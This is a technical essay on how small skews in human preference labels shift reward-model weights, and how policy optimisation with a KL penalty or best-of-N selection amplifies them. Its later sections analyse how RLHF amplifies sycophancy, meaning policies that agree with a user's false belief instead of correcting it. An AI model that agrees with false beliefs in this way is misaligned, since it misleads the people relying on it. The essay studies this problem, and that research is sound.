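M is the *information matrix*. Each entry is the average product of two feature differences, weighted by p(1 − p), so M measures the curvature of the loss in every direction. Curvature is low in a direction if few pairs in the data differ in that direction, or if the preferences within those pairs are nearly certain.

Take two features, length and detail, scaled so that their differences have a variance of 1. Longer answers tend to be more detailed, so let the correlation between the two differences be 0.8, and suppose every p is close to 0.5. The matrix is then

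M = 0.25 × [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The curvature is 0.45 along the sum of the features, where both weights rise together, and 0.05 along their difference, where one rises as the other falls. A bias of 0.03 towards both features raises both weights by 0.07. A bias of 0.03 towards length and 0.03 against detail moves each weight by 0.6, nine times as far. Few pairs show what raters think of length without detail, so the data hold the weights only loosely in that direction.

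The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the shortage of pairs that lowers the curvature also limits how much skew can build up in b. If the skew is never more than 5 percentage points and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the weights can move by a total of 0.12 along the sum and 0.36 along the difference, which is three times as far.

Each displacement changes the reward gap by about 0.16 on a typical training pair, so the two errors would look equally serious in tests on similar pairs. Their effects differ on unusual pairs. If padding makes an answer one unit longer and one unit less detailed than its rival, the displacement along the difference changes the gap between the two answers by 0.50, while the displacement along the sum doesn't change it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on padded answers of this sort.

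### Skew on a feature the model lacks

Raters might also favour a quality that the model doesn't represent. Suppose they choose warmer responses too often, by 5 percentage points for each unit of difference in warmth, and the target gives no extra credit for warmth. If warmth is one of the model's features, its weight rises by about 0.2 and the other weights don't change, but nobody can tell from the labels how much of warmth's weight is due to the skew. Du and colleagues make the same point about labels from language models. If a labeller's deviation from the target depends on the same features as the reward, and nothing limits its size, the labels determine only the sum of the reward and the deviation.

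If warmth isn't among the features, the skew has to go elsewhere. Write W for the difference in warmth, so that δ = 0.05W and

b = 0.05·E[W·X]

Each feature in the model gets a bias proportional to how closely it varies with warmth. If length is the only feature and has a correlation of 0.5 with warmth, the bias is 0.025 and the weight on length rises by 0.1. The model learns to reward length because warm responses in the data tend to be longer.

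The effect can be harder to predict with several features. Suppose the model again includes length and detail, which have a correlation of 0.8, and warmth has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with detail. The displacement rule then raises the weight on length by 0.19 and lowers the weight on detail by 0.11. The weight on detail falls even though warm responses are slightly more detailed than others, because they are less detailed than their length would suggest. The model therefore approximates warmth best with more weight on length and less on detail. Anyone who looked only at the fitted weights would wrongly conclude that raters disliked detail.

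A language model used as a reward model has no such list of features, but the same problem arises because labels carry so little information. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which response won but not which qualities decided the choice. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore rewards any pattern that predicts the winner. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to use surface cues in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of preferences. Those cues do predict the chosen response in that collection, as jargon did in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

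Errors also arise when raters overlook something. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. An algorithm that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulated demonstrations of routes through a grid, each type of wrong assumption about a person's options had a median loss of zero, but a few cases had very large losses. At worst, the algorithm inferred the opposite of the true reward. In a preference comparison, we know which two responses the rater was shown, but a rater who skims the second and misses its main advantage makes a mistake similar to the shopper's.

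Missing features cause errors even if the labels aren't skewed. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a true reward that no weighted sum of the available features can match. If the closest weighted sum is within ε of the true reward for every response, the paper's bound on how far the trained policy falls short includes a term of 2ε. More labels shrink the rest of the bound but leave this term unchanged. A reward model probably has both skewed labels and missing features, and we can't tell from its errors on new responses how much each contributes.

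### Small human errors and large reward errors

These calculations require knowing how δ varies with the features. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked what we can conclude if we know only that our model of human behaviour is nearly right. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the reward the person is pursuing. The algorithm assumes a model of how people act, usually that they choose better actions more often, and finds the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the assumed model by the KL divergence between people's behaviour and the model's predictions.

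Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any limit on the divergence, however small. It shows that there is a possible human who stays within that limit, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

One of their examples has a single action, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ. When θ is near 0, low actions earn more, and when it is near 1, high actions do. The person in the example behaves as the algorithm assumes unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they overvalue a tiny interval around one action, which makes actions there a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the person still almost never acts within it, so the divergence between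 their behavior and the model is tiny. But if the interval is at 1 and the only recorded action is 1, the algorithm infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person has to err at exactly the actions that end up in the dataset. The same construction doesn't work on comparisons, since a label has only two possible values and δ must be small when the divergence is small. But large reward errors can still arise when preferences are nearly certain. If p is 0.999 and q is 0.9999, the divergence is only 0.0007, yet the fitted gap is too large by 2.3. With probabilities even closer to 1, the divergence can be arbitrarily small and the error arbitrarily large.

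Their second theorem gives conditions that rule this out. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With unlimited data, the inferred reward gives the data at least as high an average log-likelihood under the assumed model as the true reward does. Strong concavity makes this gap at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. The gap also can't exceed the divergence between real behaviour and the assumed model at the true reward, because no model can predict behaviour better than the true probabilities do. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times that divergence.

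For a single preference pair, c is the smallest value of σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) over the allowed range of gaps. For gaps between −3 and 3, c is 0.045. Moving q from 0.50 to 0.53 gives a divergence of 0.0018, so the bound on the error is 0.28, compared with a true error of 0.12. For gaps between −10 and 10, c is 0.000045 and the bound is 8.9, so the guarantee is useful only if we can rule out nearly certain preferences.

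With several features, the theorem's assumption fails as stated, because a single pair provides no curvature in directions where its two responses don't differ. The short argument still works if we average the curvature over all pairs and set c to the average in the direction where it is lowest. In the length-and-detail example, that direction is the difference between the two features.

The assumption can also fail for sensible behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as the parameter increases, which a concave function can't do. A neural network's rewards needn't be concave in its weights either, so the theorem doesn't cover most reward models.

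The paper's experiments tested whether ordinary human errors distort the inferred reward as badly as the first theorem allows. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with hazards on the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The algorithm had to infer the goal's value, and in both cases small divergences led to small errors.

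Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the algorithm infers where the pad is. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game. For a more realistic test, the team recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

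This is encouraging evidence that ordinary errors don't resemble those of the hypothetical human in the first theorem. But each experiment inferred a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With one parameter, an error can't spread between correlated features, and there is no poorly tested direction in which a small bias could move the fit a long way.

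## Whether real training runs meet the theory's assumptions

Skewed labels shift the equilibrium, which is where training ends up if it continues long enough with ever smaller steps and an endless supply of new labels. Real reward models train for a limited number of steps on limited labels, so a run may stop short of the equilibrium or settle somewhere else.

### Short runs

Published recipes show what developers do in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the reward model behind InstructGPT, and *Command A* (2025) describes the one behind a commercial language model, which developers trained in two stages. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) and *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) give recipes for research models. These runs all go through the data once:

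| Recipe | Batch size | Highest learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 64 | 0.000009 | Cosine curve down to 10% |
| *Command A*, first stage | 1,024 | 0.00004 | Cosine curve |
| *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* | 32 | 0.00008 | Cosine curve down to 10% |
| *Tiny Reward Models* | 256 | 0.000015 to 0.000094 | Straight line down |

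The theory requires the learning rate, or step size, to fall during training while the steps still have an infinite sum. The learning rate does fall, but every run ends, so the sum is always finite. The synthetic-critique models trained for only 155 steps, using Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a parameter rarely moves by more than the learning rate in one step. The learning rates for the whole run add up to about 0.007, so few parameters can have moved farther than that, although billions of changes this small can still alter a model's scores a great deal.

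Whether a run is long enough to get close to equilibrium depends on the curvature. In the length-and-detail example, the curvature was 0.45 along the sum of the two features and 0.05 along their difference. With plain gradient steps, 10 units of clock time cover 99% of the distance to equilibrium in the first direction and 39% in the second. By then, a skew that would eventually move each weight by 0.6 along the difference has moved it by only 0.24. Stopping early therefore limits the damage from skew in flat directions, but the model has also learned only 39% of what it could learn from sound labels along the difference.

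InstructGPT's developers found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to performance. This suggests the run was long enough to converge along the directions that affect performance most. It is weaker evidence about convergence along flat directions, which have little effect on the loss for ordinary pairs.

### Guarantees after a finite number of steps

Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme*, bounded the error after n steps. They pick a step at random, giving larger steps a proportionally higher chance, and bound the expected squared size of the average update there, bias included. If the step sizes fall like 1/√n, the bound is

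(a constant) × log n/√n + 2c₀

where c₀ allows for bias. If the bias is never larger than ε, we can take c₀ = ε². For the pump with a bias of 0.6, a starting point of 2 and noise with a variance of 1, their theorem gives a bound of 2.2 after 10,000 steps and 0.87 after a million. It never falls below 0.72. The pump does much better than this, because its average update, bias included, is zero at 5.3.

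The bound implies that the root-mean-square gradient of the intended loss is eventually at most about 2.4ε. Tadić and Doucet's bound for analytic losses, of order η^(1/2), is much larger when the bias is small, but it covers every step late in the run, while Karimi and colleagues' bound covers a typical step. In the circular valley with a sloping floor, the parameter spends most of each lap on the gentle part, so the short steep drop hardly affects the average.

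After 155 steps, log n/√n is 0.41. The second stage of Command A's training used about 350,000 samples in batches of 16, which is at most about 22,000 steps. After that many steps, log n/√n is about 0.07. Nobody knows the constant that multiplies log n/√n for a real network, so these figures show only how slowly the guarantee improves.

Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024), in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, proved convergence with probability one, along with rates, but their theorems require

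Σ α(n)·μ(n) < ∞

where μ(n) limits the size of the bias at step n. A constant bias fails this condition whenever the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the theorems don't cover a lasting skew. They could apply if a developer kept improving the instructions to raters until the skew faded. For example, if the bias falls like 1/√n, the noise has bounded variance and the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the loss approaches its minimum faster than 1/n^λ for any λ below 1/2. The pump beats this rate too. With a bias of 0.6/√n, its displacement was about 0.4/√n, so its loss falls like 0.16/n.

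### Constant steps and adaptive optimisers

With a constant step size α, the parameter keeps jittering and its average position shifts by an amount of order α. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the jitter is of order √α and that the shift disappears when the loss is quadratic.

For a pair with a target probability of 0.80 and a skew of 0.03, the target gap is 1.386 and the equilibrium is 1.586. With a constant step size of 0.1, the gap varies around an average of about 1.602, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Doubling the step size raises the average to about 1.619. Dieuleveut and colleagues suggest Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which doubles the first average and subtracts the second. Here it gives 1.586, which removes the error from the constant step size but none of the error from the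 skew.

Dependence between successive measurements adds to the constant-step error. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, found that this error has three parts, all proportional to the step size, which come from dependence in the data, nonlinearity and the interaction of the two. Averaging over the run reduces the variance but doesn't remove any of the three. Shuffling preference labels should remove most of the dependence, such as that between labels a tired annotator gave on the same afternoon. Hadavi, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Markovian Noise*, proved that the error remains of order α, the step size, even when the parameter influences the data, as happens when a model generates its own training data.

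These errors are probably small compared with the effect of a serious skew, because most training recipes reduce the learning rate to a tenth of its peak or less. They are also easy to detect, since lowering the learning rate shrinks them.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam multiply each update by a matrix A(n) that depends on earlier gradients. If A(n) is invertible and doesn't depend on the current label, the average update is A(n)·(h + b), which is zero exactly where h + b is zero. Rescaling then changes the path and speed of learning but doesn't move the equilibrium.

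Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, proved bounds for two adaptive optimisers, Adagrad and RMSProp. For smooth losses, the bound on the expected squared gradient after n steps is of order log n/√n plus a term for the bias. They also ran Adagrad on a ten-dimensional quadratic loss, adding random noise and a bias to every gradient. The effect of a constant bias persisted, while a bias that shrank like 1/n^(1/4) gave results no worse than no bias. In this setting, the shrinking bias adds its square, about 1/√n, to the loss, and the rest of the error falls at the same rate.

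Their result doesn't quite cover the usual training methods. They compute A(n) before seeing the current gradient, whereas Adam includes that gradient in the running average that sets its scale. A large error therefore partly shrinks its own step, which can turn lopsided noise into bias, as taking the sign of a reading did in the pump example. The effect should be slight, because Adam's default setting gives the current gradient a weight of only a thousandth in the average.

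### Bounded parameters and smooth losses

Many limit theorems assume that the parameter stays bounded, which Karandikar and Vidyasagar consider a very strong assumption. In their example, the parameter can grow without bound even though the bias fades to zero. But the mean update in that example already pushes the parameter away from the root, which never happens with the Bradley–Terry loss when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

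The main danger for a reward model is a unanimous preference, because the reward gap then has no equilibrium. The gap keeps growing, but so slowly that the run could look finished. A gap that starts at zero reaches about 4.6 after 100 units of clock time and only about 9.2 after 10,000.

Some common practices stop the gap from growing without limit. *Tiny Reward Models* used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, with a coefficient of 0.00001. Adding −0.00001·θ to the update for our single pair makes the gap settle at about 9.3. Command A's developers replaced some labels of 1 with 0.999, which makes the gap settle at 6.9. Both methods bias the update, but a finite gap is probably more useful than an infinite one.

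Karimi and colleagues' theorem for dependent data assumes bounded updates instead of bounded parameters. A model that uses a weighted sum of features can easily satisfy this assumption. The label minus the model's prediction always lies between −1 and 1, so the update is bounded if the features are.

Smoothness is a smaller concern. The Bradley–Terry loss is analytic when the reward is a weighted sum, and Bolte and colleagues' theorem allows for the kinks in many neural networks. Rounding in computer arithmetic is a larger departure from smoothness. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes reward models trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 in bfloat16, a compact number format. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would erase a change of 0.00001 to a weight of that size. Training software often avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

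### Reused labels

The most important mismatch is with the assumption that noise averages to zero given the past. This assumption is reasonable on a first pass through the data, because the model hasn't seen the labels before.

Now suppose 100 raters compare one pair. Each chooses the first response with probability 0.70, but by chance 74 of them do so. If training goes through these labels repeatedly, the average update is 0.74 − σ(θ), and the gap settles at 1.05 instead of 0.85. Further passes can't correct this because they reuse the same labels. The chance excess of 0.04 has become a bias, which differs from skew only in that a new set of 100 labels would probably change it.

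Stopping after one pass doesn't remove this sampling error. At best, a single pass ends with about the same error as fitting all 100 labels at once. But stopping early gives a large network less opportunity to memorise individual labels.

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly when trained for several passes over the data. Command A's developers saw performance collapse on a second pass, and *RLBFF* (2025) limits its Bradley–Terry models to one pass for a similar reason. But reuse isn't always harmful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained many reward models with different settings, and eight of the 18 best had gone through the data twice. *A Long Way to Go* found no significant fall in accuracy even after five passes.

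Labels may not be independent even in a single pass. A ranking of nine InstructGPT responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. A rater who misjudges one response can therefore mislabel up to eight pairs.

### When skew outweighs noise

Suppose n independent labels measure the same probability. The share of raters who choose the first response differs from p by the skew δ plus a chance error. The chance error averages to zero, so

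average squared error = δ² + s²/n

where s is the standard deviation of one label. The two terms are equal when n = s²/δ². For a fairly even preference, s is about 0.5, so a skew of 0.03 equals the sampling error at 0.25/0.0009, or about 280 labels. The typical error is then 0.042. Ten times as many labels reduce it to 0.031, and no number of labels can take it below 0.03.

When raters nearly always choose the same response, their labels vary less, so the sampling error falls to the size of the skew after fewer labels. If raters choose the first response 98% of the time, the sampling error matches a skew of 0.03 after about 22 labels.

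Correlation between raters delays the crossover. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of raters in groups of 200, the variance of the average is 20.9 times as large as for independent raters:

| Skew | Independent labels at crossover | Labels in correlated groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 52,000 |
| 0.03 | about 280 | about 5,800 |
| 0.05 | 100 | about 2,100 |
| 0.10 | 25 | about 520 |

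The number of groups matters most. With only five, the sampling error never falls below about 0.07, however many raters each group contains. To get it below 0.03, the developer needs at least 28 groups. An error that a whole group shares is noise if the developer keeps recruiting new groups, but it acts like skew in a dataset from five groups.

Most pairs have only a few labels, so the estimate for any one pair is mostly noise. But a preference for long answers affects every pair whose responses differ in length, so the labels on all those pairs help determine the weight on length. With 350,000 independent labels, the sampling error in an average is about 0.0008, far smaller than a skew of 0.03.

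Low curvature doesn't necessarily change the crossover, because it magnifies sampling error as well as skew. In the length-and-detail example, suppose the skew can be up to 5 percentage points on any pair and is as harmful as possible in a given direction. The crossover then comes at about 160 labels along both the sum of the features and their difference.

The number of features matters more. A model with 1,000 features can accumulate sampling error in 1,000 directions. If only one direction has a skew equivalent to 0.03, the model's total sampling error exceeds the error from skew until there are about 280,000 labels. In that direction alone, sampling error falls below the error from skew at about 280 labels. More data could therefore keep improving a reward model's overall accuracy long after it has stopped correcting the weight on length.

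Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same trade-off to whole gradients when a few labels come from people and many from a language model. Let B be the size of the gradient bias in the language model's labels, and S the variance per human label that those labels can't explain. With a very large supply of model labels, the best weight on the human labels is

B²/(B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human labels in the batch. The weight is one half when n = S/B², which is the same crossover. But the formula treats the human labels as unbiased. If the raters are skewed, it corrects the language model's labels towards the raters' probability q, which may be no closer to the target.

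### Experiments with wrong labels

Neural networks can learn even when most of their labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit and still obtained more than 90% accuracy. The networks needed more data as the share of correct labels fell. They also learned when the errors favoured easily confused classes.

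The correct digit still gets the most labels, about 11 of every 101, compared with about 10 for each of the others. The size of a reward gap is much less robust. If each correct preference label came with 100 labels chosen by coin toss, the preferred response would get about 51 of the 101 labels, and the fitted reward gap would be only 0.02.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this difference between order and size in reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for one model and at 32.6% for a larger one. By the log-odds rule, the gap should halve at 25% for a nearly even preference and at about 15% for a preference of 0.95. The smaller model fits that range, but the larger model's margins shrank less than the rule predicts, so its scores probably hadn't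 reached the equilibrium for the swapped labels.

Swapping half the labels left them with no information, yet the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the preference for length probably came from the model's starting point or design. Correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so once the real signal is gone, even a slight leftover tendency to reward length can determine most of the ranking.

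*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that accuracy held up when a substantial share of labels were randomly flipped, although the models' confidence changed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded preferences, replacing a quarter of the labels at random gave a benchmark score of 0.804, and replacing three quarters gave 0.722. A systematic shift in the grades hardly affected the scores. That is weak evidence about skew, since a general shift in grades needn't favour long answers or any other kind of response.

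*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random flips to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory labels. This standard method can't reproduce a directional skew.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested sampling noise without skew. The labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model and stayed fixed during training. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% favoured the response with the lower reward, although every label was drawn with the target probability. The scaling trend seen with noiseless labels persisted, but the fit was slightly less tight, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more samples. Repeating the experiment with a skew of 0.03 towards longer answers would test the crossover directly. If the calculation is right, the error in the weight on length should stop falling after a few hundred to a few thousand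 labels, while the model's overall accuracy continues to rise.

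## What optimisation does with a skewed reward

A skew of 0.03 on an evenly matched pair gives one response a reward 0.12 higher than the other. Policy training can amplify this small difference by an amount that depends mainly on the KL coefficient β.

### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

If the policy can take any form, the problem of maximising reward under a KL penalty has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For a single prompt, the objective is

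Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the starting policy, the sums run over all responses and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

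π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by a factor that rises with the reward.

When we compare two responses, Z cancels. If the first response scores g more than the second, then

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + g/β

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the solution in this form. The table shows how often the ideal policy chooses the first of two responses when g is 0.12:

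| KL coefficient β | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 0.03 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With β = 1 and an initial policy that gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the first response 53% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. Smaller values of β amplify the skew.

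The KL coefficient acts as the curvature. Write u for the policy's log-odds and u₀ for their starting value. The slope of the objective with respect to u is

π(1 − π)·(g − β·(u − u₀))

where π is the probability of the first response. The factor π(1 − π) is always positive, so it affects only the speed of learning. The rest has the same form as the pump's biased update, −2(θ − 5) + 0.6, with β in place of 2 and g in place of 0.6. The pump moved by 0.6/2, and the policy moves by g/β. The difference is that the developer chooses this curvature, and stronger optimisation means choosing a lower one.

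Without a penalty (β = 0), nothing pulls the policy back, so any positive gap pushes the probability of the first response towards 100%. Cutting the skew from 0.03 to 0.0003 would slow this down but wouldn't change the end result. The theorems on bounded bias require the parameter to stay bounded. Here the log-odds grow without limit, so the theorems don't apply and a small bias no longer guarantees a small error.

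In practice a run may stop well before 100%, since π(1 − π) shrinks as the policy becomes more one-sided. With plain gradient steps, no penalty and a gap of 0.12, the probability of the first response rises from 50% to 89% after 100 units of clock time and to 99% after 1,000.

With a penalty, a small enough skew guarantees a small error, but the skew may have to be very small. To keep the policy within 5 percentage points of an even split at β = 0.03, the skew must be below about 0.0015. Reducing the sampling error to the same size would take more than 100,000 labels on that pair.

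### Preference collapse

Optimisation can amplify a majority preference even when the labels aren't skewed. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case where 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always gives the majority's choice. They call it *preference collapse* when a policy virtually ignores minority preferences.

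A policy that gives the more popular answer every time is correct if that is what the designer wants, but it is an error if the designer wants it to reflect the range of opinion, even though every label was sound.

Adding the KL penalty doesn't generally restore the 51/49 split, because the result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gives one response 99% of the time and raters are evenly divided, the ideal policy stays at 99% for any β above zero. Xiao and colleagues compared random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting models often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward models were more evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues suspect this happens because the responses differ in length. The probability of a response is a product with one factor for every token, so longer responses are usually less probable.

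Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the ideal probabilities proportional to e^r. The first version produced unnatural text, so they had to limit the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The final version reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But a policy that matches the reward model also copies its skew, so if raters choose a response 53% of the time instead of 50%, the policy does too.

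GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when regularisation is weak, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate its probability. Collapse therefore need not come from imperfect training, and a perfect optimiser would reach that policy more reliably.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. This suits Bradley–Terry rewards poorly, because preference labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 1.12 and 1 would give a split of 53% to 47%, while 11.12 and 11 would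 give 50.3% to 49.7%, although both pairs describe the same preferences.

Real policies also can't represent every distribution over answers, which can make collapse worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers answers that are either valid or invalid. The ideal policy at a very small β would give only valid answers while keeping their original variety, but a language model may be unable to represent that policy, and repeating a single valid answer is much easier. Suppose one achievable policy gives varied answers, of which 95% are valid, at a KL divergence of 1, and another always gives the same valid answer at a divergence of 5. The repetitive policy scores higher when β is below 0.0125.

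### When responses differ in many ways

A prompt has a vast number of possible responses, and two that both agree with the user can have very different rewards. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia extend the calculation to this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the formulas here, β is the KL coefficient, but their β is its inverse, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.

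Let A(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. Their first theorem gives the change in the probability of agreement:

probability after − probability before = Cov(A, e^(r/β))/Z

The covariance is over responses from the starting policy. The formula follows because the average of A after optimisation is the starting policy's average of A·e^(r/β), divided by Z. Here Z is the starting policy's average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the starting policy's average of A leaves the covariance of A and e^(r/β), divided by Z.

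Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. If every agreeing response scores exactly g more than every correcting one, this ratio is e^(g/β), as with two responses.

When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter. The change is then approximately

(share agreeing) × (share correcting) × (gap in average reward)/β

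For an even start, a gap of 0.12 and β = 1, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.03, as before.

When optimisation is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while correcting responses have a reward of 0 except for a rare few with a much higher one. Suppose 1% of correcting responses score 5. Agreeing responses then have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.05. From an even start, the probability of agreement changes as follows:

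| KL coefficient β | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 3% |

As β falls, agreement rises at first and then almost disappears, because e^(5/β) grows so fast that the 1% ends up with nearly all the probability. Conversely, if a few agreeing responses have exceptionally high scores, a policy that looks safe at one value of β can become sycophantic at a smaller one.

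The gap in average reward normally equals raters' average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call the *mixed-pair bias statistic*. They prove that its sign can differ from that of the majority vote, however large the majority. For large majorities, though, such a reversal requires implausibly extreme preferences. If raters choose agreement in 75% of mixed pairs, there must be some agreeing responses that they choose at most about once in 50,000 comparisons. At 90%, the figure is at most about once in 10¹⁹.

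In their example of circular preferences among four responses, raters usually prefer B to D, D to C and C to B. The statistic is +0.316, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 lower than the others, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the probability of agreement is exactly

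N·Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. With N = 100, this weighting makes a response at the very top 100 times as likely as before and one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely. A response at the median has practically no chance.

Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so some reward errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. This model ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-N picks the same responses.

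But a ranking also doesn't show how small a difference in reward is. If responses differ only in whether they agree with the user, even a reward gap of 0.0001 ranks every agreeing response above every other response. If half of responses agree to begin with, the best of 4 agrees 94% of the time, and the best of 16 almost always does.

Other differences in quality usually affect the ranking too. Suppose scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and agreeing responses score 0.12 higher on average. The best of 16 then agrees about 55% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 60%. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same divergence as the best of 1,000, about 5.9, would have β ≈ 0.29 and would also agree about 60% of the time. At equal KL divergence, best-of-N therefore amplifies this skew about as much as training does. But training can go much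 further. At β = 0.1 the policy agrees 77% of the time, and matching that by sampling would take impractically many responses.

### When the skew does no harm

The policy's behaviour depends on the total reward gap, and skew is only part of that gap. Suppose raters give agreement an undeserved 0.12 but also penalise false statements by 1. The gap is then −0.88, so a policy that starts out equally likely to agree or disagree with a false belief ends up agreeing 29% of the time at β = 1 and about 0.01% of the time at β = 0.1. Stronger optimisation (lower β) therefore makes this policy more accurate despite the skew. The same 0.12 would still determine which response the policy favours when two responses are equally accurate and otherwise equally good.

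A skew also has little effect if the starting policy almost always agrees with the user or almost always corrects them. The formula for weak optimisation includes the share of responses that agree multiplied by the share that correct, and this product is close to zero when either is rare. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model is therefore partly protected if it assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes.

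The protection weakens as β falls. With a gap of 0.12, a behaviour that starts at 10% becomes more likely than not when β drops below 0.055. The threshold is 0.026 for a behaviour that starts at 1% and 0.017 for one that starts at 0.1%. Reducing the starting probability from 10% to 0.1% therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of only about three. A behaviour is ruled out at every β only if its starting probability is exactly zero.

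### Reward gaps in public reward models

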